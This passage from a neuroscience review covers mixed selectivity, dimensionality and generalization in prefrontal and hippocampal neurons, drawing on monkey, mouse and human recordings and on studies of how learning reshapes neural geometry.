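One of these neurons responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only if object C had come first. A large proportion of the 237 neurons showed some form of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

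### Decoding a variable after removing average selectivity

Physiologists usually call a neuron selective for a variable if its average firing rate differs between the variable's values. To test whether a neuron is selective for task type, they would compare its average rate over the 12 recall conditions with its average rate over the 12 recognition conditions.

Averaging across rules can hide information about the object. The nonlinear neuron introduced earlier fired at 2 for object A and 6 for object B under rule 1, and at 5 and 1 under rule 2. Its average rate is 3.5 for both objects, so the usual test would show no selectivity for the object, even though anyone who knew the rule could tell from the neuron's rate which object the animal had seen.

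Rigotti and colleagues tested how much of this hidden information the recorded population carried. They trained a decoder to identify one variable from the population's activity on some trials, and tested it on others. Accuracy peaked close to 100% for each of the three variables. They then added noise to every neuron's responses so that its average firing rate was the same for all values of the chosen variable, while the differences between individual conditions remained. Finally, they measured how well a decoder could identify the variable from the altered data.

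The decoder could still identify all three variables. Its accuracy for task type started at chance and rose towards the level for the unaltered data during the trial. This pattern makes sense if the remaining information lies in combinations of variables. Before the first object appears, there are only two conditions, recall and recognition, and equalizing their averages leaves nothing to decode. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons. Rigotti and colleagues got similar results when they instead subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response.

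A linear readout can't always extract information that is present in this way. If every neuron has the same average rate in the recall and recognition conditions, so does any weighted sum of the neurons. A single readout therefore can't exceed its threshold in all 12 recall conditions and stay below it in all 12 recognition conditions. The simpler example has the same limitation, because telling A from B with the nonlinear neuron and a pure rule neuron is an exclusive-or problem. Near-perfect decoding requires combining several readouts, such as one for each condition.

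### Counting the patterns a readout can produce

In the second analysis, Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the performance of linear readouts, because noise inflates any direct count of dimensions. Assigning one of two responses to each of the 24 conditions gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. To test a pattern, they trained the readout on some trials to give the assigned response in each condition, then checked its responses on the rest. They estimated the number of patterns, *N*, that a readout could produce in this way and took log₂*N* as the dimensionality.

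If the readout can produce every pattern, the formula gives exactly 24 dimensions, counting the points' offset from the origin as one. Below that maximum, the formula is less precise. For example, the flat arrangement of four conditions supports 14 patterns, so the formula gives log₂14, or about 3.8, although the arrangement has only 3 dimensions including the offset.

The estimated dimensionality rose as the readout used more neurons, and levelled off near the maximum in both delays. The maximum is 8 in the first delay, when only the first object and the task define the conditions, and 24 in the second. Rigotti and colleagues also simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same noise level as the recorded ones. In the second delay, the simulated population stayed below 8 dimensions. The formula for additive codes gives the same limit of 8: one dimension for the baseline, one for the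 task and three for each of the two objects. By the log₂*N* measure, a population with 24 dimensions supports 65,536 times as many patterns as one with 8.

The population reached 24 dimensions only after Rigotti and colleagues enlarged it with resampled neurons. They made each resampled neuron by swapping the object labels of a recorded one, so that its responses to A, B, C and D became, for example, responses to B, D, A and C. This procedure assumes that for every recorded neuron, the prefrontal cortex contains others with the same kind of tuning but different preferred objects.

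Relabelling can't make a linear neuron nonlinear, because a sum of separate responses is still a sum under new labels, but it does add variety. Suppose one neuron fired only in the recall task, when object C came first and A second. Its relabelled copies would cover all 12 ordered pairs of objects. Two such neurons, one for each task, and their copies could fill all 24 dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues checked that resampling didn't create artificial dimensions. They also found that most activity patterns were fairly dense and that the sparsest responses contributed little to the high dimensionality, so cells resembling grandmother cells are unlikely to have produced the result.

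The estimate cannot exceed 24, the number of conditions in the experiment, and an experiment with more conditions might have revealed more dimensions. Reaching this maximum does not require strong mixing, because even a weak interaction adds a dimension, and adding neurons averages out the noise that would hide it. The number of neurons that a readout needs therefore indicates the strength of the mixing better than the value at which the estimate levels off.

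Pooling the data adds another uncertainty, because Rigotti and colleagues combined neurons recorded at different times into one population, as if they had been recorded together. Neurons in a working brain share some of their noise, and shared noise doesn't average out as a population grows. The researchers found that ignoring these correlations had little effect on decoding accuracy. But the recordings contain no information about shared noise between neurons from different sessions, and the resampled neurons don't correspond to real neurons that could be used to check the result.

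Within these limits, the result shows that the recorded neurons combined the variables nonlinearly and in varied ways. Rigotti and colleagues argue that it is also evidence against the idea that all the important nonlinear steps take place inside single neurons, for example in their dendrites, because firing rates could then have stayed low-dimensional. To illustrate the flexibility of the recorded activity, they trained a simulated neuron to use it for a new, virtual task.

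### Dimensionality on error trials

A trained readout can extract information from the recorded activity that the monkey's brain does not necessarily use. Rigotti and colleagues looked for a link to behaviour by comparing correct trials with error trials. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the comparison covers only the recall task, which had 12 conditions. It uses the activity of the 121 neurons with enough error trials during the middle 800 milliseconds of the second delay, before the monkey could respond.

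The dimensionality came close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and was significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both the first and the second object as accurately on error trials as on held-out correct trials. The prefrontal neurons therefore still carried the information the monkeys needed when they chose wrongly, so a loss of information about the objects does not explain the drop in dimensionality.

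Rigotti and colleagues then divided each neuron's response into a linear part, the sum of its separate responses to the variables, and a nonlinear remainder. Dimensionality was still significantly lower on error trials after they removed the linear part, but the difference between correct and error trials became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. Dimensionality therefore fell on error trials because the nonlinear part weakened.

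Several simpler explanations didn't account for the fall:

- The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%, so the readout had almost equal amounts of data to learn from.
- Changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons and in the density of activity couldn't explain the difference.
- The decoder's equal accuracy for the objects wasn't a ceiling effect, in which performance is too high on both kinds of trial for a difference to show.

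A principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, supported the same conclusion.

Rigotti and colleagues describe nonlinear mixing as the most useful and most fragile component of the neurons' selectivity. They argue that it makes neurons more sensitive to signals unrelated to the task. Suppose *z* is such a signal, perhaps the animal's alertness, which changes from trial to trial. If a neuron fires at *a* + *b* + *z*, a change in *z* shifts its rate equally in every condition, but if it fires at *abz*, the same change alters the differences between conditions, which a readout relies on. Too much variation in irrelevant signals could disrupt the nonlinear part of the activity while leaving each object decodable.

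In their account, this disruption makes the downstream readout fail. But the data are correlational, and the disruption and the error could instead share a cause. For example, a lapse of attention could weaken nonlinear mixing in area 46 and separately impair the choice of eye movements elsewhere in the brain. The controls for firing rate and variability make some versions of this explanation less likely but can't exclude it.

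It's also unclear whether the monkeys needed 12 dimensions. Twelve conditions allow 4,096 response patterns, and the correct eye movements in the recall task depend on only a few of them. Rigotti and colleagues accept that complex tasks don't strictly require high dimensionality, but think it makes the circuit much simpler to build. Neurons in a recurrent network have to produce suitable activity at every moment of a trial, so the network must perform many more classifications than an observer can infer from the final response.

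### Later comparisons of correct and error trials

In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the same recordings and found that random connections only partly explain the observed mixing. This reanalysis is not an independent replication. Later experiments with other animals and tasks have given conflicting results.

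The closest parallel comes from mice. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the rewarded direction depends on the combination of a sample cue and a later test cue, as in exclusive-or. The study compared correct and error trials with identical cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86% less information about the exclusive-or combination on error trials. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, which suggests that they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

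This supports a link between nonlinear mixing and correct choices, although in another species and outside the prefrontal cortex. However, the mouse's turn matches the rewarded direction on correct trials and is opposite to it on errors. A cell that signals the planned turn can therefore look like one that combines the two cues, unless the analysis separates the two signals.

*Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that nonlinear mixing predicts performance in monkeys. In the spatial task, a monkey saw a square at one of eight locations and then, after 1.5 seconds, a second square at the same location or the one diametrically opposite. After another delay, the monkey looked at a green target if the locations matched and at a blue one if they didn't. The researchers tested whether a neuron's response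 to the location of the second square depended on whether it was a match.

In trained monkeys, Dang and colleagues found this interaction in 12.3% of neurons while the second square was visible and in 6.2% during the delay that followed. About 5% of neurons would pass their statistical test by chance. They compared equal numbers of correct and error trials in more than 150 neurons, measuring the interaction with an F ratio, which is the size of an effect relative to the noise. They also compared dimensionality in populations of 50 neurons, but for only four conditions, so it could fall far less than with the 12 conditions of the recall task.

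A harder task didn't produce more mixing either. When monkeys had to remember only a stimulus's shape, 4.1% of neurons mixed the shape with whether the stimulus was a match, compared with 4.4% when the monkeys also had to remember its location. Both figures are below the false-positive rate of 5%, so the neurons may not have mixed the two in either task.

*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports a second negative result from the same laboratory. In this task, a monkey kept its gaze still if the second square matched the first in location, and looked at the second square if it didn't. Across 167 prefrontal neurons, the F ratio for the interaction between a square's location and whether it came first or second averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. The paper notes that mixing was rare to begin with, which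 may have hidden any further decline, and that few error trials were available.

An F ratio averages about 1 when there is no interaction, so the correct trials in this comparison had no measurable mixing that could weaken on error trials, which makes the first caveat more serious. The result suggests that monkeys can do this task with little mixing of location and order, but it can't show whether strong mixing supports performance. Over the longer timescale of a session, however, the average F ratio for prefrontal neurons rose from 0.99 to 1.15 as the monkeys' overall accuracy improved.

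The tasks also allow different kinds of error. In the second spatial task, the two locations could be as little as 11.25 degrees apart on the circle around the fixation point, so a monkey could mistake a nonmatch for a match because its memory of the first location had drifted, even if its neurons combined the variables well. In the recall task of Warden and Miller, the neurons still encoded the identities of both objects when the monkey made an error, so the failure more likely came later, when the monkey had to use what it remembered.

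High dimensionality may also be limited to certain stages of a task. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports both pure- and mixed-selectivity neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex during a comparison of two numbers. Activity early in the trial combined several factors, but the decision itself occupied only a low-dimensional part of activity space. The second delay in Warden and Miller's experiment comes before any decision, while the animal must still remember both objects and the task.

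### Testing whether mixing causes correct choices

All of these comparisons are observational. Showing that mixing is useful to the monkeys would require removing it while they perform the task. Rigotti and colleagues removed the nonlinear part of the responses on a computer, after the monkeys had made their choices, so they could measure the effect on a simulated readout but not on the monkeys' performance.

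Removing the nonlinear part in a living brain would be much harder. Prefrontal neurons with different response properties aren't grouped by location, so cooling a patch of cortex or injecting a drug into it would silence pure and mixed neurons together. Even a method that silenced only chosen neurons would remove the linear part of their responses along with the nonlinear part. A convincing experiment would have to lower the dimensionality of the neural activity while keeping both objects decodable, as Rigotti and colleagues saw on error trials, and then show that the monkeys made more mistakes.

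## Recordings that test generalization and follow learning

A population can have the highest possible dimensionality even if its activity has no structure. Suppose each of eight conditions evokes its own random pattern across thousands of neurons. A linear readout can separate those conditions into any two groups. But a readout trained to distinguish object A from object B under one rule performs at chance under another, because the patterns under the two rules are unrelated. An animal that relied on such a code would have to relearn each object under every rule.

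The analysis of Warden and Miller's recordings revealed high dimensionality but didn't test for generalization across conditions. Later studies measured both dimensionality and generalization in the same neurons, and one group followed them over several weeks while monkeys learned a new rule.

### A square, a cube and a distorted cube

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, define shattering dimensionality as the accuracy of a linear readout averaged over all balanced dichotomies, which split the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies and eight have 35. Despite its name, the measure is an accuracy, with a chance level of 0.5 and a maximum of 1. They train the readout on some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions.

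Tests of cross-condition generalization hold back whole conditions from training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a readout that learns to tell circles from triangles using only red stimuli and then has to classify blue ones. Bernardi and colleagues average the accuracy over all choices of training conditions. With eight conditions in two groups of four, and three from each group used for training, there are 16 choices. They call a variable abstract if a readout generalizes better than it would if the conditions lay at random positions in activity space.

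When the four conditions defined by two variables form a square, a linear readout can decode either variable perfectly but can classify at most three of the four conditions correctly for exclusive-or. Its highest average accuracy across the three classifications is therefore about 0.92. Generalization is perfect for both variables because the boundary that separates A from B under one rule also separates them under the other.

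A third two-valued variable turns the square into a cube, with corners at +1 or −1 on each of three axes. A linear readout can separate only 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Three of these are the variables themselves, and in the other four the readout follows a majority vote of the three variables. For the remaining 28, it gets six or seven of the eight conditions right at best, but its average accuracy over all 35 is still 0.89. A purely additive code can therefore have a fairly high shattering dimensionality.

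Eight more neurons, each firing at a rate *d* in a single condition and silent in the rest, would push each corner of the cube in its own direction. Any *d* above zero makes all 35 dichotomies possible. Such specialized cells aren't necessary, since the rotation that Johnston and colleagues describe would spread their responses over all eleven neurons.

The table gives a readout's accuracy when the noise on each axis is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. For exclusive-or, the readout is trained on all eight conditions, and each condition lies *d*/√8 from the readout's boundary. For the single variable, the readout is trained on only two neighbouring corners of the cube, and the other conditions lie 2/√(4 + 2*d*²) from its boundary.

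| Distortion, *d* | Exclusive-or of two variables | One variable, in untrained conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not separable | 99% |
| 1 | 81% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 64% |

At *d* = 2 the population has high shattering dimensionality and generalizes well. Bernardi and colleagues found the same in their simulations for a surprisingly wide range of distortions. If the cube disappears and only the eight added neurons remain, every untrained condition falls exactly on the boundary and the readout performs at chance.

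They also compute a parallelism score. When a variable changes value, the population's activity moves in some direction. The score measures how similar that direction is across circumstances by averaging the cosines of the angles between the directions. It is 1 for the cube and only 0.33 for the distorted cube at *d* = 2, so fairly loose alignment can be enough for good generalization when noise is low.

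### A hidden context in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on a task with four fractal images. A monkey held down a button, looked at one of the images for half a second, and then either released the button or kept holding it. Each image had one correct action, and correct responses to two of the images earned a liquid reward. After 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and two of them swapped reward status. (On a tenth of the trials a coloured frame gave the context away, and the researchers left those trials out.)

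The monkeys learned to infer the switch. Once they had experienced the new contingencies with one or more images, they responded correctly more often than chance to images they hadn't yet seen in the new context. Their accuracy then settled at about 90%.

The researchers recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The eight trial conditions combined three binary variables: context, correct action, and value (whether the trial brought a reward). The first analysis covered the 900 milliseconds of activity ending 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. This was too early for the neurons to respond to the image, so the action and value were those of the previous trial.

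A readout could identify most of the 35 dichotomies from this activity. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate. But few dichotomies generalized, and those that generalized best were task variables. Context and value generalized in all three areas. Action generalized in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a readout trained on every condition could identify it there too.

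An additive code can also have high shattering dimensionality, as the undistorted cube shows. Bernardi and colleagues therefore simulated populations whose eight conditions lay at the corners of a box, and adjusted the lengths of its sides until context, value and action generalized as well as in the recordings. In 100 simulations per area, shattering dimensionality never reached the recorded value, and the simulated average was more than ten standard deviations below it. The recorded geometry was thus closer to a distorted box, with enough order for the main variables to generalize and enough nonlinear mixing to support many other dichotomies.

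Few neurons responded to a single variable, and the ability to generalize didn't depend especially on those neurons. This is consistent with pure and linear mixed codes being equivalent for a linear readout. Bernardi and colleagues warn that the linear part often dominates a single neuron's response, so an experimenter examining neurons one at a time can easily miss the small nonlinear parts that make the population high-dimensional.

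The geometry changed within a trial. From 100 to 1,000 milliseconds after the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to 0.88 or 0.89 in all three areas. A readout could still identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal activity with about 0.9 accuracy, but it no longer generalized above chance. Generalization for context was also weak in the anterior cingulate but stronger in the hippocampus. The monkey has to combine the image with the context at this stage to choose an action, which could explain why dimensionality rose and generalization fell. The monkey made the decision too quickly for the researchers to measure the geometry during it.

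#### Errors and other limits

Decoding of context generalized less well before errors than before correct responses. Accuracy on this test fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding of context fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, nearly as much as generalization did in the two frontal areas. The falls in ordinary decoding weren't significant, but their estimates were about three times as uncertain. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the monkeys' errors had more to do with the format of the information about context than with its loss, and they don't establish that the information stayed intact.

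In the 2013 analysis of the recall task, dimensionality fell on error trials. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different tasks and different moments in a trial. A monkey waiting for an image needs to keep track of the context, while one that has seen two objects needs to combine them with their order.

Walters (2020), in a commentary on the preprint, asked how the researchers could separate context from time, given that all trials in a block come close together. A steady drift in activity is an unlikely explanation because the contexts switched often, so drift would affect both about equally. A more basic limit is that the monkeys had experienced all the conditions many times, including those the readout wasn't trained on. Bernardi and colleagues assume that generalization by a readout is a good guide to how an animal would behave in a situation new to it, but they didn't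 test this assumption. They also point out that a monkey could infer the switch without an abstract representation of context, by memorizing which sequences of trials occur.

Artificial networks can also acquire this geometry through training. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the second layer, only these two of the 35 dichotomies generalized better than chance. Shattering dimensionality was still 0.96, so a readout could perform almost any other dichotomy as well.

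### Patients who learned to infer the context

The monkeys were already experts when the recordings began, so the experiment can't show when the generalizing format appeared. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded from neurosurgical patients with electrodes in the frontal and temporal lobes, and compared activity before and after the patients learned to infer a hidden context. As in the monkeys' task, the correct response depended on that context.

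Among the recorded regions, only the hippocampus represented several task variables in a generalizing format at the same time, and only after patients had learned to make the inference. The variables included the hidden context as well as things the patients could observe directly. When patients did not make the inference, this format was absent. Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, therefore describes the result as a correlation between the emergence of the format and a person's ability to discover and use the context.

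Some patients learned by trial and error and others after verbal instructions, and the geometry was similar in both cases. A few sentences of explanation can therefore affect the hippocampus in much the same way as direct experience of the task. *The shape of our thoughts*, a post about the work, concludes that the hippocampus is important for acquiring and using abstract knowledge quickly.

The comparison ties the format to inference more closely than the monkey data do, but it doesn't show which causes the other. A patient might form a generalizing representation after understanding the task, or might need one to understand it. Attention and motivation may also differ between people who solve a puzzle and people who don't. In the patients, the format was restricted to the hippocampus, whereas in the monkeys the two frontal areas also held context in a generalizing format between trials.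 The monkeys had practised until their performance was stable, so long training may have contributed to this difference.

### Linear mixed neurons in social gaze

Neither of these studies isolated the contribution of one type of neuron. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, using pairs of macaques that were free to look at each other or at an object. They classified each of the recorded monkey's gazes by its target and by the monkey's level of social engagement, which they inferred from how often it had looked at its partner's face or the object over 100 seconds.

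In the basolateral amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus, a readout for the target generalized across levels of engagement, and a readout for engagement generalized across targets. Only the engagement readout generalized in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and only the target readout did in the orbitofrontal cortex. The directions in activity space for the two variables were nearly perpendicular in the first two areas, at 85 and 88 degrees, compared with 69 and 78 degrees in the other two. The combinations of target and engagement were separable in all four areas.

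Qi and colleagues then sorted the neurons into pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed types. Only the amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus contained more linear mixed neurons than expected by chance, and removing these neurons from the data lowered generalization for both variables.

This supports the idea that linear mixed neurons contribute to generalization, but it doesn't show that they are better suited to it than pure neurons, since in theory a population of pure neurons generalizes just as well. A linear mixed neuron carries information about both variables, so removing it impairs a readout more than removing a neuron that carries information about only one. The decisive test is to compare removing linear mixed neurons with removing pure neurons that carry the same total information. The classification also depends on statistical tests, which can misclassify a neuron with a weak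 interaction between the variables as linear.

### Learning an exclusive-or rule from scratch

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques from the first session of a task that was completely new to them. On each trial a monkey saw a blue or green circle and then a square or a diamond. For one assignment of colours, blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond predicted a reward, and the other two pairings did not, so the reward depended on the exclusive-or of colour and shape. The shapes also came in narrow and broad versions, but their width never affected the reward.

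The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed on the screen, and they could end a trial early by looking away. With training, they did so more selectively on unrewarded trials, which the researchers used as their measure of learning. The monkeys were also slower to adjust after a change of colour than after a change of shape, and this difference grew with training. Wójcik and colleagues take this as a sign that the animals used the colour to decide how to interpret the shape, rather than memorizing four separate pairings.

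The researchers moved the electrodes before each session to record from new neurons, and in this first experiment they recorded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. They divided each monkey's sessions into four learning stages and pooled the neurons from both monkeys within each stage.

#### Random and minimal selectivity

Wójcik and colleagues compared the neurons with the random and minimal models introduced earlier. They used regression to estimate three coefficients for each neuron, for colour, shape and their exclusive-or, and treated these as the neuron's coordinates in a three-dimensional selectivity space. In the random model, the points form a round cloud, so a neuron's selectivity for one variable does not predict its selectivity for another, and selectivity for all three is equally strong on average. In the minimal model, the points lie along the exclusive-or axis because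 neurons respond only to the variable that predicts the reward.

The models predict different decoding results. A readout of the random population can identify colour, shape and exclusive-or, but none of them generalizes. A readout of the minimal population can identify only exclusive-or, which generalizes perfectly. For colour, the minimal population's generalization is below chance. If its neurons fire more on rewarded trials, a readout trained to tell blue squares from green ones learns that high activity means blue, because only the blue squares bring a reward. The relation is reversed for diamonds, so the readout gets every diamond trial wrong.

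A score below 0.5 therefore means the relation is consistent but reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports such a score in recordings from people. A readout was trained to tell left from right using activity related to a person's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen to chase and 0.32 for the position of the prey they had not chosen.

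Wójcik and colleagues tracked the change from one regime to the other by calculating the covariance matrix of the three coefficients at each stage and measuring its distance from the matrices that the two models predict. The covariance matrix describes how widely the neurons spread along each axis and whether their selectivities for different variables are correlated.

#### Changes over four stages

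In the first stage, the neurons' selectivity was statistically indistinguishable from the random model (*P* = 0.316). In the third and fourth stages, it differed from the random model and had moved towards the minimal model. The decoding results in the table changed in parallel. All of these tests are one-sided.

| Measure | Change from first to last stage | *P* value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding of colour | Fell | 0.029 |
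| Decoding of shape | Fell | Below 0.001 |
| Decoding of width | Fell | 0.032 |
| Decoding of exclusive-or | No detectable change | 0.813 |
| Shattering dimensionality, 35 dichotomies | Fell | 0.01 |
| Generalization of exclusive-or | Rose | Below 0.001 |

A separate analysis of the average activity in each condition supported the same conclusion. The direction in which activity varied most accounted for 47% of the variance in the first stage and 58% in the last.

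Nonlinear selectivity remained after dimensionality dropped, since a neuron that responds only to the exclusive-or of colour and shape is still nonlinear in those two variables. The variety of mixtures decreased, as did selectivity for colour, shape and width individually.

Exclusive-or coincided with reward in this task, so the rise in generalization could simply reflect a signal that anticipated the reward or prepared the monkey to drink. Such a signal would also generalize across colours and shapes. Wójcik and colleagues tested this possibility with a second experiment and with a reanalysis of older recordings from four monkeys, made before and after the animals learned to report whether two shapes matched. Matching is also an exclusive-or rule, but in that task the monkeys earned a reward for correct responses to both matches and nonmatches. Selectivity again moved towards the minimal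 model after training.

### New colours under the same rule

The second experiment added pink and khaki to the original blue and green. Each new colour had the same meaning as one of the old ones, so a given shape led to the same outcome after either. The four colours therefore formed two contexts of two colours each. Trials with old and new colours were mixed at random. Wójcik and colleagues focused on the period after the monkey had seen the colour but before it saw the shape, when it could not know whether a reward was coming.

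In this period the four colours differ by context and by whether they belong to the old or the new set. Only context predicts the reward. Over the four stages, decoding of set and of the interaction between set and context fell, while decoding of context did not change detectably. Shattering dimensionality, here the average decoding over three dichotomies, also fell (*P* = 0.001).

This time, the neurons responded strongly in the first stage to whether the colour was old or new, which Wójcik and colleagues interpret as an effect of novelty. Their selectivity matched the random model only in the second stage, then moved towards the minimal model in the third and fourth. The minimal population in this period responds only to context, so learning led towards pure selectivity, whereas in the first experiment it had led towards selectivity for a combination.

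The neurons' context preferences also became more similar across the two sets of colours. In the first stage, a neuron's preference for one context among the old colours was not significantly correlated with its preference among the new ones (−0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. A readout fitted to identify the context from one set also became better at identifying it from the other, although accuracy within a set stayed about the same. At the end of training, the readout was as accurate across sets as within them.

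The correlation for shape rose similarly, from 0.15 to 0.48. Exclusive-or generalized across the sets from the start, perhaps because both sets used the same shapes. The monkeys also began to selectively abandon unrewarded trials sooner with the new colours than with the original ones. Both observations fit the idea that the monkeys applied a rule they already knew, although general familiarity with the procedure could also have helped.

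### An energy cost that removes irrelevant selectivity

Wójcik and colleagues propose that learning makes selectivity minimal because spikes are expensive. Let *c* and *s* be +1 or −1 for the two colours and the two shapes, so that their product *cs* gives the exclusive-or. A neuron's rate, relative to its average, is then

*r* = *β*₁*c* + *β*₂*s* + *β*₃*cs*.

The average of *r*² over the four conditions is *β*₁² + *β*₂² + *β*₃². All three terms add to the energy, but only *β*₃ helps a readout predict the reward, so setting *β*₁ and *β*₂ to zero makes the best use of a fixed amount of energy.

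Johnston and colleagues found that fully mixed codes performed better on a similar energy measure, but their decoder had to identify the whole stimulus. When only one combination of variables matters, encoding anything else wastes energy.

The proposal was tested in a network of 400 units that began with random selectivity for colour, shape and their exclusive-or. The network learned to predict the reward, either with or without a penalty on activity. Units trained with a strong penalty became selective only for the exclusive-or, while those trained without one kept their random mixed selectivity, although training could have changed it. The minimal code produced by the strong penalty needed fewer units for a stable readout of the exclusive-or and withstood noise better.

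The simulation is limited because the network received exclusive-or as an input. Its units only had to keep that input and discard the rest, rather than compute exclusive-or from colour and shape. The result explains how irrelevant selectivity could fade, but not where the initial nonlinear selectivity comes from or whether real prefrontal neurons face a penalty strong enough to have this effect. Wójcik and colleagues note that noise or the initial strength of the connections could lead to the same minimal code.

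### How firm the learning result is

Because the monkeys made no choices, the recordings can't link the change in geometry to correct and incorrect decisions. Looking away during unrewarded trials shows that an animal anticipates the outcome, but only indirectly measures how well the animal knows the rule. Sorting the sessions by this measure instead of by date gave a similar pattern, so the change in geometry is at least associated with behaviour as well as with the passage of time.

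The researchers used one-sided tests wherever the minimal model predicted the direction of a change. Two-sided tests would roughly double the *P* values, raising those for the declines for colour and width in the first experiment to about 0.06. The declines in shape decoding and in shattering dimensionality would remain significant, as would the main results for the old and new sets of colours. The overall trend therefore doesn't depend on the choice of test, but the evidence that every irrelevant variable faded is weaker than the evidence that dimensionality fell.

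The match to the random model in the first stage rests on finding no difference in a sample of about 94 neurons. Errors in estimating the coefficients also make a match more likely, because they scatter the points in all directions and make any cloud rounder. These errors can't fully explain the match, since colour, shape and exclusive-or could all be decoded at that stage, but a modest amount of structure could still have gone undetected.

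The recordings at each stage come from different neurons, so the data can't show whether individual cells lost their selectivity for colour or cells with different preferences became active. The permutation tests reassigned neurons between stages, and two monkeys are too few to establish how much animals vary. Both experiments used a single rule, which the monkeys practised for weeks with nothing else to learn.

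### Random mixing before and after learning

Wójcik and colleagues suggest that random mixing is useful early in learning. An animal that doesn't yet know which combination of events predicts a reward benefits from a population that represents every combination, because a readout can then pick out the right one without any change in the prefrontal cortex. Over longer periods, connections within the prefrontal cortex could adapt to the rule and make the representation more efficient and robust. The early decoding of colour, shape, width and exclusive-or fits this proposal, as does the random stage in the second experiment, though that stage came only after the response to novelty had faded.

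The same recordings fit a simpler account, in which random mixing is the state of a circuit before it adapts to the task. Random connections alone could produce it, and the simulated network started out randomly mixed only because the researchers set it up that way. Early mixing would then be present whether or not it helped the monkeys. Distinguishing the two accounts would require showing that animals with higher initial dimensionality learn a new rule faster, or that lowering it slows them down, and Wójcik and colleagues showed neither.

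High dimensionality can also be a sign of disruption. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement, while generalization between movement directions declined. The paper interprets the rise as a loss of structure. An increase in dimensionality is therefore evidence of greater flexibility only if the animal's behaviour also becomes more flexible.

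Neither account of early mixing explains why dimensionality was high in the fully trained monkeys studied by Bernardi and colleagues and by Warden and Miller. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the animals learned. Their monkeys were given the whole task from the first session, and the width of the shape was never relevant. Other laboratories often teach a task in parts or switch between blocks, so information that is irrelevant now may be needed again in a few minutes.

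The tasks also differed in their demands. In the conditioning experiment, a monkey that had seen both stimuli needed to know only whether a reward was coming. In the task with hidden contexts, every image required a different action after a switch, and the monkey could infer from the outcome of one trial that the context had changed. In the recall task, the monkeys had to remember two objects and their order. Both of these last two tasks gave the monkeys a lasting reason to keep several variables and their combinations available. If dimensionality depends on such demands, nonlinear mixing can persist in one task and fade in another.

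This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies differ in too many other ways, including the brain areas, the time windows and how they chose training conditions for the readout. Training also doesn't always affect mixing in the same way. Dang and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex emerged after monkeys had learned a spatial memory task. A direct test would train animals on one rule until dimensionality fell, then teach the same animals a second rule that made the discarded variables relevant again, and check whether the lost dimensions returned.

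## Surveys of how common mixed neurons are across the cortex

Most of the recordings described so far come from a few areas that experimenters chose because they expected complex responses there, so these recordings cannot show whether mixed neurons are typical of the cortex. They also do not show whether the neurons in an area fall into distinct groups, each with its own mixture, or vary continuously.

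Selectivity is categorical if neurons fall into distinct groups based on their responses. Suppose each neuron in an area adds some number of spikes for object B and some number for rule 2. If nearly all neurons add about 4 and 0, 0 and 3, or 4 and 3 spikes, respectively, the area has three groups. If every intermediate pair of numbers also occurs, the area has no distinct groups.

The third group in this example is mixed, so categorical selectivity is not the same as pure selectivity. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case from the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. Clicks and flashes signaled the probability and size of the reward at each of two ports. The neurons formed clear clusters, but a decoder could identify every task variable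 from every cluster.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that distinct groups of neurons may serve fixed functions, while other areas can read out an ungrouped population in many ways. Groups also limit dimensionality, since a population of *k* groups, each made of identical neurons, spans at most *k* dimensions.

### Testing for clusters

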